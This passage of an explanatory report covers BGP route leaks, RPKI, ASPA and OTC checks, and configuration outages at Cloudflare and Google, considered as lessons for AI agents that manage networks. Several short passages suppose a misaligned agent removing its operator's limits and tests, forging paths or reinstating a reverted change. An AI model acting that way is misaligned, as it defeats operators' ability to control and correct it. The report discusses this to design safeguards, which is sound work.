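Packets on the leaked routes could still reach Cloudflare by going from Verizon to Allegheny, then to DQE, and then to one of Cloudflare's own providers. But Allegheny was a manufacturer whose lines served its offices and plants, and neither its network nor DQE's could carry the load. In *Cloudflare Users Burned by Internet Routing Pile-Up*, Henthorn-Iwane (2019) measured severe packet loss for users in the United States, Canada and Britain, and saw the same detour on routes to Amazon's cloud. BGP could not correct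 this by itself because it does not measure congestion, so it still treats a full line as a valid path.

Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. Its chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming, told The Register that about 10% of traffic was being directed to Verizon, but that share may differ from the share lost.

### Filters that were missing and filters that worked

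DQE, Allegheny and Verizon could each have stopped the leak with a filter. Verizon was in the best position because it connected Allegheny, which had one prefix of its own, to the whole internet. A limit on the number of prefixes Verizon would accept from Allegheny would have closed the connection almost at once. Verizon could also have checked the routes against the Internet Routing Registry, a set of public databases where networks record the routes they expect to announce. Levy searched it and found no Cloudflare routes among the entries for Allegheny or its listed partners.

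Cloudflare saw no explanation for the missing checks except "sloppiness or laziness". When The Register asked Verizon why it had not filtered the routes, Verizon said only that some of its home internet customers had experienced an intermittent disruption.

Noction, which makes the optimiser, acknowledged that its product had generated the smaller prefixes and said that filtering had been inadequate at all three networks. Critics had asked why the product did not mark its routes with NO_EXPORT, a standard label that tells a neighbouring network not to pass a route on. Noction answered that routers often lose the label when passing routes to each other, and that the label does not suit companies with several autonomous systems. Levy thought it would have helped greatly in this case. Noction's objections are reasons not to rely on the label alone, but they do little to justify omitting it where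 it would work.

Cloudflare and Noction each had an interest in blaming someone else, but their accounts agree on how the routes travelled. Snijders, who worked for the carrier NTT, had long opposed optimisers that invent smaller prefixes and recommended turning them off. But he did not blame them alone, and called the incident "a cascading catastrophic failure both in process and technologies".

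The large carriers AT&T, NTT and Telia rejected the leaked routes that Verizon offered them. The largest networks, known as tier 1, all connect directly to one another and buy access from nobody. If one tier 1 network offers a route that passes through another tier 1 network further along, a smaller network has almost certainly leaked it. The three carriers used a filter that discarded such routes, including the usual leaked path, which ran from Verizon, a tier 1 network, through Allegheny and DQE to Level 3, another tier 1 network. AT&T was also checking routes against RPKI, which would have rejected the split prefixes. AT&T's traffic with Cloudflare showed no disturbance that day.

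The leak began at about 6:30 a.m. in Pennsylvania, and Cloudflare's engineers had difficulty reaching DQE or Verizon. They eventually got through by phone to someone at DQE who could stop the announcements to Allegheny, and traffic then recovered. More than eight hours after the leak began, Verizon had still not answered Cloudflare's emails and calls.

Of the systems in these incidents, DQE's optimiser is probably the closest to an AI agent that manages routes. It chose and changed routes continuously, without a person approving each change. It optimised for the goal its operator had set, and the prefixes it created worked inside DQE. The error was in the controls that should have kept them there. Noction says that when it first lets the product change live routes, it sends test announcements to check that they stay inside the customer's network. The result of such a test can become outdated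 when a neighbouring network changes its connections, as Snijders suspected Allegheny had done. An operator that gives an agent similar powers would need to keep checking which routes leave its network, including after changes made by other networks.

### January 2026: one deleted condition in Miami

Cloudflare had been sending some IPv6 traffic for its Bogotá data centre through Miami. IPv6 is the newer kind of internet address, used alongside IPv4. An upgrade made the detour unnecessary, so Cloudflare wanted to stop announcing Bogotá's prefixes from Miami. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* how the attempt caused a route leak.

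A router's export policies determine which routes it announces to each outside neighbour. On the Miami router, nine of these policies had a rule to announce routes of type "internal" whose prefixes were on a list for Bogotá. Cloudflare's automation deleted the list from all nine policies but left the rest of the rule in place, so the rule then applied to every internal route.

| Route held by the Miami router | With the Bogotá list | After its deletion |
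|---|---|---|
| Bogotá's prefixes, received over Cloudflare's backbone | Announced | Still announced |
| Meta's prefixes, received over Cloudflare's backbone | Not announced by this rule | Announced |
| Routes received in Miami directly from an outside network | Not announced by this rule | Not announced by this rule |

The word "internal" was misleading because in the software of Juniper, which made the router, it covers any route that one router receives from another inside the same network, whoever owns the addresses. When a peer such as Meta gives Cloudflare a route in one city, Cloudflare distributes it over its backbone to routers elsewhere, and the Miami router then treats it as internal. That router therefore announced all the IPv6 prefixes that Cloudflare shares over its backbone. These presumably still included the Bogotá prefixes, so the change seems to have also failed at its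 original purpose.

Routing records show that Cloudflare received a route to one of Meta's prefixes from Meta and leaked it to Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers. Lumen passed it to Cogent, and it eventually reached a network that supplies data to a monitoring station. Herdes and Strickx describe the leak as a mixture of types 3 and 4. They also say that Cloudflare passed some peers' routes to other peers, which corresponds to type 2.

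Telia's network number appears in several of the recorded paths, so this time Telia passed leaked routes on. The filter that had protected it in 2019 probably could not detect them, because it looks for another tier 1 network further along the path, and these paths contained only Cloudflare and Meta beyond Lumen.

The error resembles the one at Rogers, where staff deleted a filter but left in place the rule it had restricted. In both cases, the deletion made the remaining rule apply much more broadly. Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance", and a reviewer would have seen nine deleted lines that all named Bogotá. An AI agent given the same task could easily propose the same edit. To catch the mistake, an engineer or agent would have to know how a Juniper router interprets "internal", or work out which routes the new policy would announce. Cloudflare has since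 begun adding automatic tests for empty or faulty rules.

Cloudflare caused the 2026 leak even though it publishes data on other networks' leaks and had campaigned for better filtering since 2019. Herdes and Strickx say the leak was very similar to an outage Cloudflare caused in 2020.

### Twenty-five minutes

An engineer merged the change into Cloudflare's repository at 19:52 UTC, and the leak began at 20:25, when the automation ran on the Miami router. The network team started investigating at 20:40 and declared an incident four minutes later. At 20:50 an operator restored the old configuration by hand and paused the automation on that router.

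Pausing the automation mattered because the faulty change remained in the repository until 21:47. If the automation had run again in the 57 minutes before then, it could have reinstalled the error. Cloudflare let it resume at 22:40, after checking that the faulty rule was gone. An AI agent needs a similar pause, because a mistaken agent that finds its change missing might restore it in good faith. The pause must remove the agent's ability to write to the router, since an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

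During the leak, providers and peers sent the Miami router traffic for networks that were not Cloudflare's customers. Firewall filters on Cloudflare's routers accept only traffic for its own services and customers, so they discarded this traffic, at a peak rate of about 12 gigabits per second. The extra traffic also congested the backbone between Miami and Atlanta, which slowed traffic for Cloudflare's customers and probably caused some of their packets to be lost.

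Cloudflare has not said how many prefixes it leaked or how many networks and users lost traffic. The figure of 12 gigabits per second counts only traffic that Cloudflare's own filters dropped, so it is not directly comparable to the 15% of traffic that Cloudflare lost in 2019.

### What kept each leak from doing more damage

| | June 2019 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Optimiser's routes, which DQE sent to a customer | Deleted condition in Cloudflare's export policies |
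| Where the leak reached the wider internet | Verizon's connection to one customer | One Cloudflare router in Miami |
| Addresses affected | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Duration | 2 hours 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Who stopped it | DQE, after Cloudflare telephoned | Cloudflare |

The two incidents differed most clearly in how quickly they were reversed. The 2026 error was reversed faster because the company that noticed it also controlled the faulty router, whereas in 2019 Cloudflare noticed the problem quickly but could only ask others to act. A network that causes a leak may be slower to notice it than the networks it affects, since its own services can keep working. An operator that uses agents would therefore need staff whom other networks can reach at any hour and who can override the agents immediately.

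Each incident affected only one kind of internet address, by luck rather than as a planned safeguard. In 2019, Allegheny did not use IPv6, so it could not leak IPv6 routes. Phones and computers with both kinds of address could often switch to IPv6 when IPv4 failed. Levy saw IPv6's share of Cloudflare's traffic to Verizon rise during the leak, but warned that the fall in IPv4 traffic alone would also raise that share. In 2026, the faulty policies covered only IPv6.

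Cloudflare's automation ran on a single router, which limited the error to the neighbours connected in Miami. If it had made the same edit on routers in many cities, other networks could have picked up the leaked routes in many more places. But one connection can be enough, as it was in 2019, if the neighbour is large, accepts every route and receives smaller prefixes than anyone else is announcing. Cloudflare's published account doesn't indicate that the company split any prefixes, so in 2026 the leaked routes generally had to compete with the original ones.

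In 2019, larger lines at Allegheny and DQE would have let more packets through to Cloudflare. In 2026, larger lines would have eased the congestion towards Atlanta, but the firewall would still have discarded the other networks' traffic. The firewall kept Cloudflare from having to carry that traffic, but it also meant that the packets were lost instead of reaching their destinations by a longer route.

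Filters at neighbouring networks are the only safeguard in these cases that the network making the error does not control. This makes them especially useful against a misaligned agent. An agent with full control of one company's routers might be able to remove that company's own limits and tests, but it could not change the filters at other companies. These filters check incoming routes and work equally well regardless of the sender's intent. Their weakness is that each operator decides whether to install them.

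### How often networks leak routes

Route leaks are common, and few spread as far as the one in 2019. Qrator Labs, which monitors global routing, counted an average of 1,913 autonomous systems leaking routes each month in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview*, 2026) and 1,996 in the second (*Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents*, 2026). That is about one in forty networks. The company counts each network once a month however many leaks it causes, so the number of separate leaks may be much higher.

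Qrator calls a leak global if it passes certain thresholds for prefixes affected, networks affected and spread. It recorded seven global leaks in each of those two quarters. For the third quarter of 2026, ComNews' *CURATOR зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports 11, which the security firm CURATOR called abnormally high. Qrator Labs' *Q3 2025 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* counted four a year earlier. If CURATOR's figures continue Qrator's series, as they appear to, there were 25 global leaks in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly three a month. Quarterly counts this small can vary widely by chance, so one high quarter is weak evidence of a lasting increase.

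About 2,000 networks leak routes in a typical month, but only a few leaks spread globally, because other networks usually filter out the faulty announcements or choose better routes. They would probably contain an AI agent's mistake at a small company in the same way. A mistake at a large carrier, or at a customer whose provider does not filter announcements, would be more dangerous.

Routing data seldom show why a leak happened. CANTV, Venezuela's state-run provider, leaked routes on 2 January 2026, hours before a US military operation in the country, and a security newsletter suggested that someone might have used the leak to gather intelligence. In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes thought an accident more likely but could not be certain. CANTV had leaked routes 11 times since the beginning of December, the affected prefixes belonged to its own customer, and it had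 made many of the leaked paths look longer, which makes other networks less likely to use them. Outsiders would also struggle to explain a leak by an AI agent. They could see which network sent the routes and when, but they would need the operator's records of the agent's instructions and actions to judge whether it had made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

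## RPKI and related routing checks: which of these errors they stop

A neighbouring network can filter out a faulty route only if it has something to check the route against. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides signed statements for this. Older ones cover who may announce a prefix, and newer ones cover the path a route has taken. A separate addition to BGP marks routes that should go no further than a network's customers. These checks could have stopped much of the 2019 and January 2026 leaks. They could not have helped Facebook, because they examine announcements and Facebook's routes had disappeared.

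### How a ROA is issued and checked

Networks get their addresses from five regional registries, directly or through a provider, and RPKI relies on the same registries to confirm who holds which block. According to *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025), a company activates RPKI in its registry's online portal and receives a certificate for its addresses. It can then sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a statement that a given AS may announce a given prefix.

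Most companies let the registry run the cryptography for them. At ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean, 98% of the 8,403 organisations with RPKI services in early 2026 had chosen this option, according to *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026). About 15% of these organisations had never created a ROA.

A ROA's three fields are the prefix, the AS that may originate it, and a maximum length (APNIC, 2025). The maximum length limits how finely the AS may split the block. Each operator runs software that downloads ROAs, checks their signatures and reduces them to a plain list of prefixes, AS numbers and maximum lengths, so routers do not process ROAs directly. Route origin validation compares incoming announcements with this list and has three possible results.

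APNIC's *Where did my packet go?* (2022) gives a real ROA as an example. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, authorised AS3333 to announce 193.0.0.0/21 with a maximum length of 21. If no other ROA covers those addresses, a router sorts announcements as follows. AS64500 and the last prefix are reserved for examples.

| Announcement | Comparison with the ROA | Result |
|---|---|---|
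| 193.0.0.0/21 from AS3333 | AS and length both match | Valid |
| 193.0.1.0/24 from AS3333 | Right AS, but 24 is more than 21 | Invalid |
| 193.0.0.0/21 from AS64500 | Wrong AS | Invalid |
| 198.51.100.0/24 from AS64500 | No ROA covers the prefix | Not found |

An announcement is valid if it matches any one ROA, so a holder can authorise several networks by signing a ROA for each. APNIC advises operators to reject invalid routes and accept the rest. An operator that also rejected routes without a ROA would cut itself off from more than a quarter of the internet's prefixes.

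Validation works well against accidents like the one in February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a smaller range of YouTube's addresses. Its provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours (IPinfo, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, 2026).

Some Brazilian providers made a similar mistake in September 2024, when the country ordered them to block X. Madory (2025) found in *Routing Security Landscape* that the only misdirected X routes that appeared in public routing data were those without ROAs. Other networks had probably rejected the rest, and X kept working outside Brazil.

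### How many routes have ROAs, and how far invalid ones spread

IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, found valid ROAs for 70.3% of routed prefixes on 28 September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. The share had risen by only three or four points in each of the two previous years. Much of the jump came from China, whose national registry began issuing ROAs for the country's main providers in April. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, reports that Chinese coverage rose from 4% to 81% in a few months. Outside China, the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, about the same pace as before.

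Large holders have a similar influence elsewhere. Gouda and colleagues calculated in 2025 that just ten organisations could raise global ROA coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6. They also found that 47% of the IPv4 prefixes without ROAs needed little technical work. Large blocks are harder to cover when their holders have passed parts on to customers, because a ROA for the whole block can make a customer's announcement invalid if the customer's part has no ROA of its own.

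Fewer networks reject invalid routes than create ROAs. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of measurement points had route origin validation in February 2026. The share was 61.3% in ARIN's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. Creating a ROA carries little risk, but an operator that starts rejecting routes may cut off customers whose ROAs are out of date. APNIC therefore recommends that operators first only monitor invalid routes, then reject some of them, and finally reject them all.

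Invalid routes do not spread far, because most of the largest carriers reject them. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, published by the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), reported in 2024 that all but a couple of the biggest transit providers did. Smaller networks that buy access only from carriers that reject invalid routes never receive most of them. But a network that rejects an invalid route can still lose packets to it if another network along the way has accepted it.

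The size of the effect is harder to measure. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public archives had a route to each prefix. The typical count was 596 for a valid prefix, 595 for one without a ROA and 2 for an invalid one. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of rejection, because some invalid routes are local arrangements that would not have spread far anyway.

Comparisons within one network are more informative. WIND TRE, an Italian provider, announces 34 routes that its own ROAs do not allow. None of them reached more than 77 of the monitoring routers, while the valid blocks around them reached about 617. Kentik had earlier estimated that an invalid result reduces a route's spread by one-half to two-thirds. Madory also cites test prefixes that RIPE NCC and Job Snijders announce, some deliberately invalid and others valid. Over the years, the invalid ones have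 lost reach while the valid ones have gained it, which is good evidence that rejection causes the difference.

If an AI agent mistakenly announced another company's prefix and that prefix had a ROA, the announcement would probably do much less damage today than Pakistan Telecom's did. The networks closest to the agent's operator would remain the most exposed, because the route might reach them without passing through a carrier that checks it.

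### The US proposal to require security plans

In June 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, tried to speed up adoption by proposing that broadband providers write confidential plans for securing BGP and that the largest also report their progress every quarter (FCC, 2024). The plans would have centred on RPKI. The FCC based its authority mainly on a recent decision to classify home broadband as a telecommunications service, according to *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

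A federal appeals court set that decision aside on 2 January 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025). This removed the proposal's main legal basis, and no final rule appears to have followed. In November 2025 the FCC (2025) also withdrew a separate cybersecurity ruling and the requirements proposed with it, so the agency seems unlikely to revive the routing plans for now.

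The proposal had opponents from the start. Writing on behalf of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, Morris and Polk (2024) warned in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security* that regulating routing security could have catastrophic effects far beyond the United States. Even without a rule, some cloud companies still put commercial pressure on customers by requiring them to create ROAs before using their services.

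### ASPA: checking the path against lists of providers

Route origin validation checks only the prefix and the network at the far end of the path. In most route leaks, both are correct and the fault lies elsewhere on the path. To address this, a network can publish an Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a signed list of all its providers. A network without providers, such as a tier 1 carrier, lists only the number 0.

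*BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on the rule that a network should pass to its providers and peers only its own routes and those of its customers. When a route arrives from a customer or peer, every earlier step on its path should therefore go from a customer to one of its providers. A route from a provider may also then pass from providers down to their customers, so the check follows customer-to-provider links inward from both ends of the path and tests whether the two chains meet, with at most one step between peers.

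In the 2019 leak, for example, Verizon received routes from its customer Allegheny along a path that began at Cloudflare and went through Level 3 and DQE. This path has four networks, so for the route to be valid, each network from Cloudflare to DQE must be a customer of the next.

| Step | Is the second network a provider of the first? | Longest possible climb |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare to Level 3 | Yes | Continues |
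| Level 3 to DQE | No, Level 3 has no providers | Ends at 2 |
| DQE to Allegheny | No, Allegheny is DQE's customer | Has already ended |

The climb ends at two, so the path is invalid and Verizon should reject the route. Level 3's record alone would be enough to invalidate the path. If Level 3 had no record but DQE did, the longest possible climb would be three, which is still too short. If neither had a record, the path would be unknown, and the draft recommends treating unknown paths like valid ones.

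Because a missing record never makes a path invalid, networks can adopt ASPA one at a time. Two networks that both register records and check paths can protect each other even if no other network has adopted ASPA. If one of them gives a route to a customer or peer and somebody leaks it, the other will always detect the leak when the route arrives from its own customer or peer, provided that nobody has deliberately removed networks with ASPA records from the path. A few large carriers could therefore block many leaks. In 2019 some carriers protected one another with filters they had to coordinate by hand, and Azimov and colleagues intend ASPA to replace such filters.

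ASPA also offers some protection against deliberately false paths, which a misaligned agent might produce. A network must still trust its own providers, as Zhang and Herdes point out in *ASPA*, and ASPA does not check the routes that the network itself sends out. *ASPA-based AS_PATH Verification for BGP Export* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding such a check, but no working group has adopted this individual draft.

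Very few networks have ASPA records so far. APNIC (2026) counted 87 at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and estimated that about 0.5% of the networks in the global routing system had one. Two of the five registries, RIPE NCC and ARIN, offered the service at the start of 2026, and APNIC planned to follow by the middle of the year.

ASPA is also not yet a finished standard. By early August 2026, the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had agreed on the draft by Azimov and colleagues but still had to send it on for final review. Azimov and colleagues issued another version on 24 August. Cisco, a major router manufacturer, had reported only an early field trial, so most existing ASPA records cannot yet lead anyone to reject a route.

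### BGP Roles and the Only-to-Customer mark

The standard RFC 9234 adds the business relationship between two networks to BGP itself. Each operator sets its role on every connection, such as customer, provider or peer. When both sides do so, their routers compare the roles as they connect. If one side is set to "customer" and the other to "peer", the connection fails, and the operators discover their disagreement before it can cause a leak.

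The roles control a mark called Only to Customer (OTC). A router adds the mark when it announces a route to a customer or peer, or when it receives an unmarked route from a provider or peer. A router that follows the standard announces marked routes only to customers and rejects any marked route that arrives from a customer. Either step stops the leak without a hand-written filter.

Herdes and colleagues looked for the mark in routes that Cloudflare received from its direct neighbours over three months in 2026 and found 67 networks that set it. They identified only 36 likely users in public routing data. Both methods miss some networks, but even several times these numbers would be a tiny share of the 80,000 networks on the internet.

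One obstacle is that some router software doesn't support the standard. As of August 2026, Juniper and several open-source projects supported it, Cisco planned to add it to one of its main systems, and Arista, Nokia and Huawei did not support it. Operators also have to schedule maintenance to apply a role, because they must restart each BGP connection.

Herdes and colleagues found another obstacle when they announced test routes that already had the mark. About 33% of the IPv4 paths and 17% of the IPv6 paths they observed had lost it. Most of these paths ran through one of two tier 1 networks, Arelion (formerly Telia's carrier business) or GTT. Both deliberately removed unfamiliar fields from announcements because a single malformed field could once make distant routers drop their connections. In guarding against that kind of spreading failure, they were disabling a protection against another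 kind. Arelion stopped removing the mark after Cloudflare contacted it, but GTT had not stopped by August.

### What the checks would have done in four incidents

Neither ASPA nor OTC was in use when the 2019 leak happened, and few networks used either in January 2026. The table shows what each check could do in the same circumstances if the named networks adopted it.

| Incident | Route origin validation | ASPA | Roles and OTC |
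|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019, split prefixes | Rejects those that exceed a ROA's maximum length | Verizon rejects them if Level 3 or DQE has a record | Allegheny does not send them, or Verizon rejects them if they are marked |
| June 2019, prefixes at their original size | Accepts them | Same as above | Same as above |
| January 2026, Cloudflare's leak in Miami | Accepts the routes | Lumen rejects Meta's routes if Meta has a record | Cloudflare's router does not send them |
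| October 2021, Facebook's withdrawals | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
| February 2026, Cloudflare's withdrawals | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

Route origin validation could have stopped the split prefixes, the most harmful part of the 2019 leak, because the maximum length in a route origin authorization (ROA) is meant to exclude them. But Gouda and colleagues found that ROA coverage had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 since 2019, to about half of the routed address space, so it must have been near a fifth at the time. Most of the affected networks had no ROAs that could have protected them. A generous maximum length would also have removed the protection, which supports APNIC's advice to keep the limit as tight as possible.

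The OTC mark might have been less dependable in 2019 than ASPA, because DQE's optimiser may not have copied a mark from Level 3's original routes to the split ones. If it didn't, Verizon could have detected the leak through OTC only if DQE or Allegheny had added a new mark. The path still showed that the routes had come through Level 3, which is the information ASPA would have needed.

Route origin validation would not have stopped the January 2026 leak, because the leaked Meta prefixes still had Meta at the end of the path and apparently had not been split. ASPA would have caught it with a single record listing Meta's providers. Lumen received a path that ran directly from Meta to Cloudflare, and the record would have shown that Cloudflare was not one of those providers.

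Roles could have stopped this leak even earlier, without help from any other company. Cloudflare's routers would have marked Meta's routes when they arrived from a peer, and the Miami router would then not have sent them to providers or other peers, even though the faulty export policy allowed it. Cloudflare has since started introducing Roles across its network.

The same check would block an AI agent that made the same edit to an export policy, unless the agent could also change the roles. An agent with full control of the routers could remove the roles, by mistake or on purpose, but it could not switch off an ASPA check at Lumen. The two checks therefore complement each other, and Azimov and colleagues also recommend using both for technical reasons.

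### Why no check can object to a withdrawal

A BGP withdrawal contains little more than the prefix, so it has no path to compare with ASPA records and no origin to compare with a ROA. Even if it had an origin, a ROA would not help, because it permits a network to announce a prefix but does not require it to. A prefix with a ROA but no route is normal, since its holder may be keeping it in reserve or carrying out maintenance.

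Neighbours also have good reason to obey withdrawals. A network usually withdraws a route because it can no longer deliver the packets. If its neighbours kept the old route instead of trying another path that might work, their traffic would reach a dead end, as some DNS queries did in Facebook's outage.

Other networks can't tell whether a withdrawal is a mistake, because they have no record of what its operator wanted. The protection has to come from the operator's own systems, such as the audit tool that should have stopped Facebook's command. Even if every network adopted RPKI, ASPA and Roles, an agent that can withdraw its operator's prefixes would be just as dangerous to that operator as it is today.

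### When the RPKI data are wrong or missing

Operators also make mistakes when configuring ROAs. At 09:30 UTC on 18 March 2025, APNIC signed the first ROA for North Korea's addresses, with a maximum prefix length of 22. The country's only internet provider announced four /24 prefixes, so all of its routes became invalid. *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* (Madory, 2025) uses public routing data to show that by 09:36 the routes had begun to disappear from networks around the world. Arelion, GTT, Verizon and other carriers dropped one of the routes, but it remained visible from about 100 monitoring points, partly because three other large networks never stopped carrying it.

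North Korea corrected the error more than 16 hours later by publishing more ROAs. Its routes had worked without any ROAs until that morning, because networks accept routes when they find no ROA covering them. Madory writes that the most common ROA error he encounters is a maximum length shorter than the prefixes in use. In February 2026, APNIC found that wrong AS numbers had overtaken this error as the main cause of invalid IPv4 routes.

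Someone with access to the records can also cause such an outage deliberately. In January 2024, an intruder altered the ROAs of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, and disrupted its service.

Missing ROAs have been much less harmful. Some time before February 2025, a failure lasting several hours let all of Taiwan's ROAs expire. They had covered 98.5% of its addresses. Madory found no disruption of traffic. The routes changed from valid to not found, and other networks still accepted them. Taiwan lost its protection against false announcements for those hours, but nobody appears to have made one that caused significant harm.

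| Fault in the ROA data | Status of the holder's routes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong ROA, as in North Korea | Invalid | Many networks reject the routes |
| All ROAs missing, as in Taiwan | Not found | Traffic continues without protection |

The registries' own systems also fail in ordinary ways. APNIC publishes special ROAs that name AS0, meaning no network may announce the prefix. According to APNIC's *Service Announcement* (2026), a maintenance error in March 2026 caused the registry to publish expired copies of these ROAs on and off for almost 20 hours. Staff were slow to fix the problem partly because they suspected the alerts were wrong. APNIC reported that the same records expired again two weeks later because a configuration error in the monitoring platform had suppressed the reminder to renew them.

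Giving an AI agent access to ROAs would therefore carry a different risk from giving it access to routers. Other networks filter routes using the ROAs that an operator signs, so an agent with access to the operator's registry account could make its routes invalid without changing any router. The operator cannot try out a ROA on a small part of the internet first, because every network that checks ROAs downloads the same data. One ROA can also cover many routes. Kentik found that one for China Mobile expanded to nearly 20,000 entries.

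Software can easily catch some errors before a ROA is published by comparing it with the routes the company currently announces and warning if any would become invalid. This check would have caught North Korea's mistake immediately. Gorman says ARIN is developing a preview of this kind. APNIC recommends that operators keep ROAs and router configuration consistent by generating both from the same data and checking them automatically at every change.

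ASPA records will need the same care once networks start rejecting routes based on them. Zhang and Herdes warn that leaving a legitimate provider off a record could then cause other networks to drop traffic. An engineer or agent that connects a new provider will have to add it to the record before sending routes through it. Azimov and colleagues also recommend listing emergency providers in advance, so that an operator does not have to wait for a new record to spread during an outage.

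## Google and Cloudflare, 2025 to 2026: faulty configuration spread by automation

The checks in RPKI and ASPA apply to routes that pass between networks. Inside a large company, software also distributes configuration data, such as customers' quotas, lists used to recognise attacks and records of which addresses to announce. No outside network receives this data before it takes effect. Google and Cloudflare tried new programs on a small part of their systems first, but sent much of their configuration data everywhere within seconds. Four large outages between June 2025 and February 2026 began with configuration data sent this way.

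### Google Cloud, June 2025: a record with blank fields

Programs use Google Cloud through APIs, interfaces that accept requests such as starting a server or storing a file. A program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission to make each request and is within its quota. It runs separately in every region and reads its rules from a database there. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the Google customer Ventrata, reproduces the incident report in which Google explained how one fault still reached every region.

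On 29 May 2025 Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code did not handle policies with an empty field, but the release did not reveal this fault because the code would run only once a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. Google had released the code without a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature for a few internal projects before customers get it. Google concluded that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging, the test environment.

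At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google manages quotas globally, so its systems copied the record to every region within seconds. Service Control read the record, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

Google's two accounts leave some doubt about whether a person or an automated system wrote the record. In its initial analysis, which TrustLayer passed on to customers in *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update". In its full report, Google mentioned only a policy change and added that it froze manual policy pushes afterwards.

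Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew its cause within ten, whereas Rogers needed 14 hours to find the cause of its outage. Within 40 minutes, Google's engineers had used a "red button" included with the new code to switch it off everywhere. But their speed could only shorten the outage, because every region had failed before anyone started to investigate.

The smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs can avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, which means waiting for a random time after a failure and doubling the maximum wait after each further one. If 1,000 copies restart together and each waits a random time of up to eight seconds, the database receives about 125 requests a second instead of 1,000 at once. Service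 Control did not do this, so engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1, a large region in Iowa, took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

The outage mostly affected the control plane. According to BTW Media, servers and streams that were already running could largely continue, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or enlarging them. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that services that depended on Google's APIs also failed, including Spotify and some of Cloudflare's products. Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the company posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers' own monitoring also failed to warn them because it ran on Google Cloud.

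Google promised to copy such data gradually, leaving time to detect errors, even when the business wants it everywhere at once. It also promised to make Service Control fail open, which means letting requests through when a check breaks. Some customers might then exceed their quotas for a while, but that is far less harmful than a worldwide outage. Failing open would be much more dangerous for a check that controls who can read a customer's files.

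### Cloudflare, November 2025: a file that grew too large

On 18 November 2025, a file used to detect bots (automated programs) caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The file listed the traits of a web request, called features, that a machine learning model used to score how likely it was that a bot had sent the request. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every server, because attackers change their methods quickly.

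Cloudflare produced the list of features with a database query that looked up a table's column names. Its database software, ClickHouse, spreads data over many machines. Users query tables in a database called "default", and these draw on underlying tables in another database, "r0". Until that day, a lookup of column names returned only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a change that gave users explicit permission to see the tables in "r0" too. The change was meant to let the company apply access rules and limits to each user and keep one bad query from harming others. But the query for the feature file did not specify a database, so it began to return the same columns again from "r0".

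Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles web requests, reserved memory for up to 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only about 120. Some features may have appeared more than twice, or the figures may count different things.

The limit was meant to prevent the bot module from using too much memory, and it correctly detected the oversized file. But the programmers had assumed that the file would always load, so when it didn't, the newer version of the proxy stopped and returned error pages for all traffic that depended on the bot module. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors.

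Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster after another. A staged rollout contains an error only if the results of the change also stay within the stage. This one did little to limit the damage because the file went to every server, no matter which part of the cluster had produced it. If half the cluster had been updated, for instance, about half the files would have been faulty, and each faulty file would have reached the whole network.

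### Why Cloudflare first suspected an attack

The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find. A good file could follow a bad one five minutes later, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, because internal errors rarely behave this way and the company had recently seen a series of very large attacks. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was faulty and the failure became steady.

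Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at about the same time, which strengthened the suspicion of an attack. The page runs on another company's infrastructure and does not depend on Cloudflare's, so some of the engineers concluded that an attacker might be targeting both. Unlike Google's status page, which had failed in June because it shared the faulty infrastructure, Cloudflare's failed for an unrelated reason.

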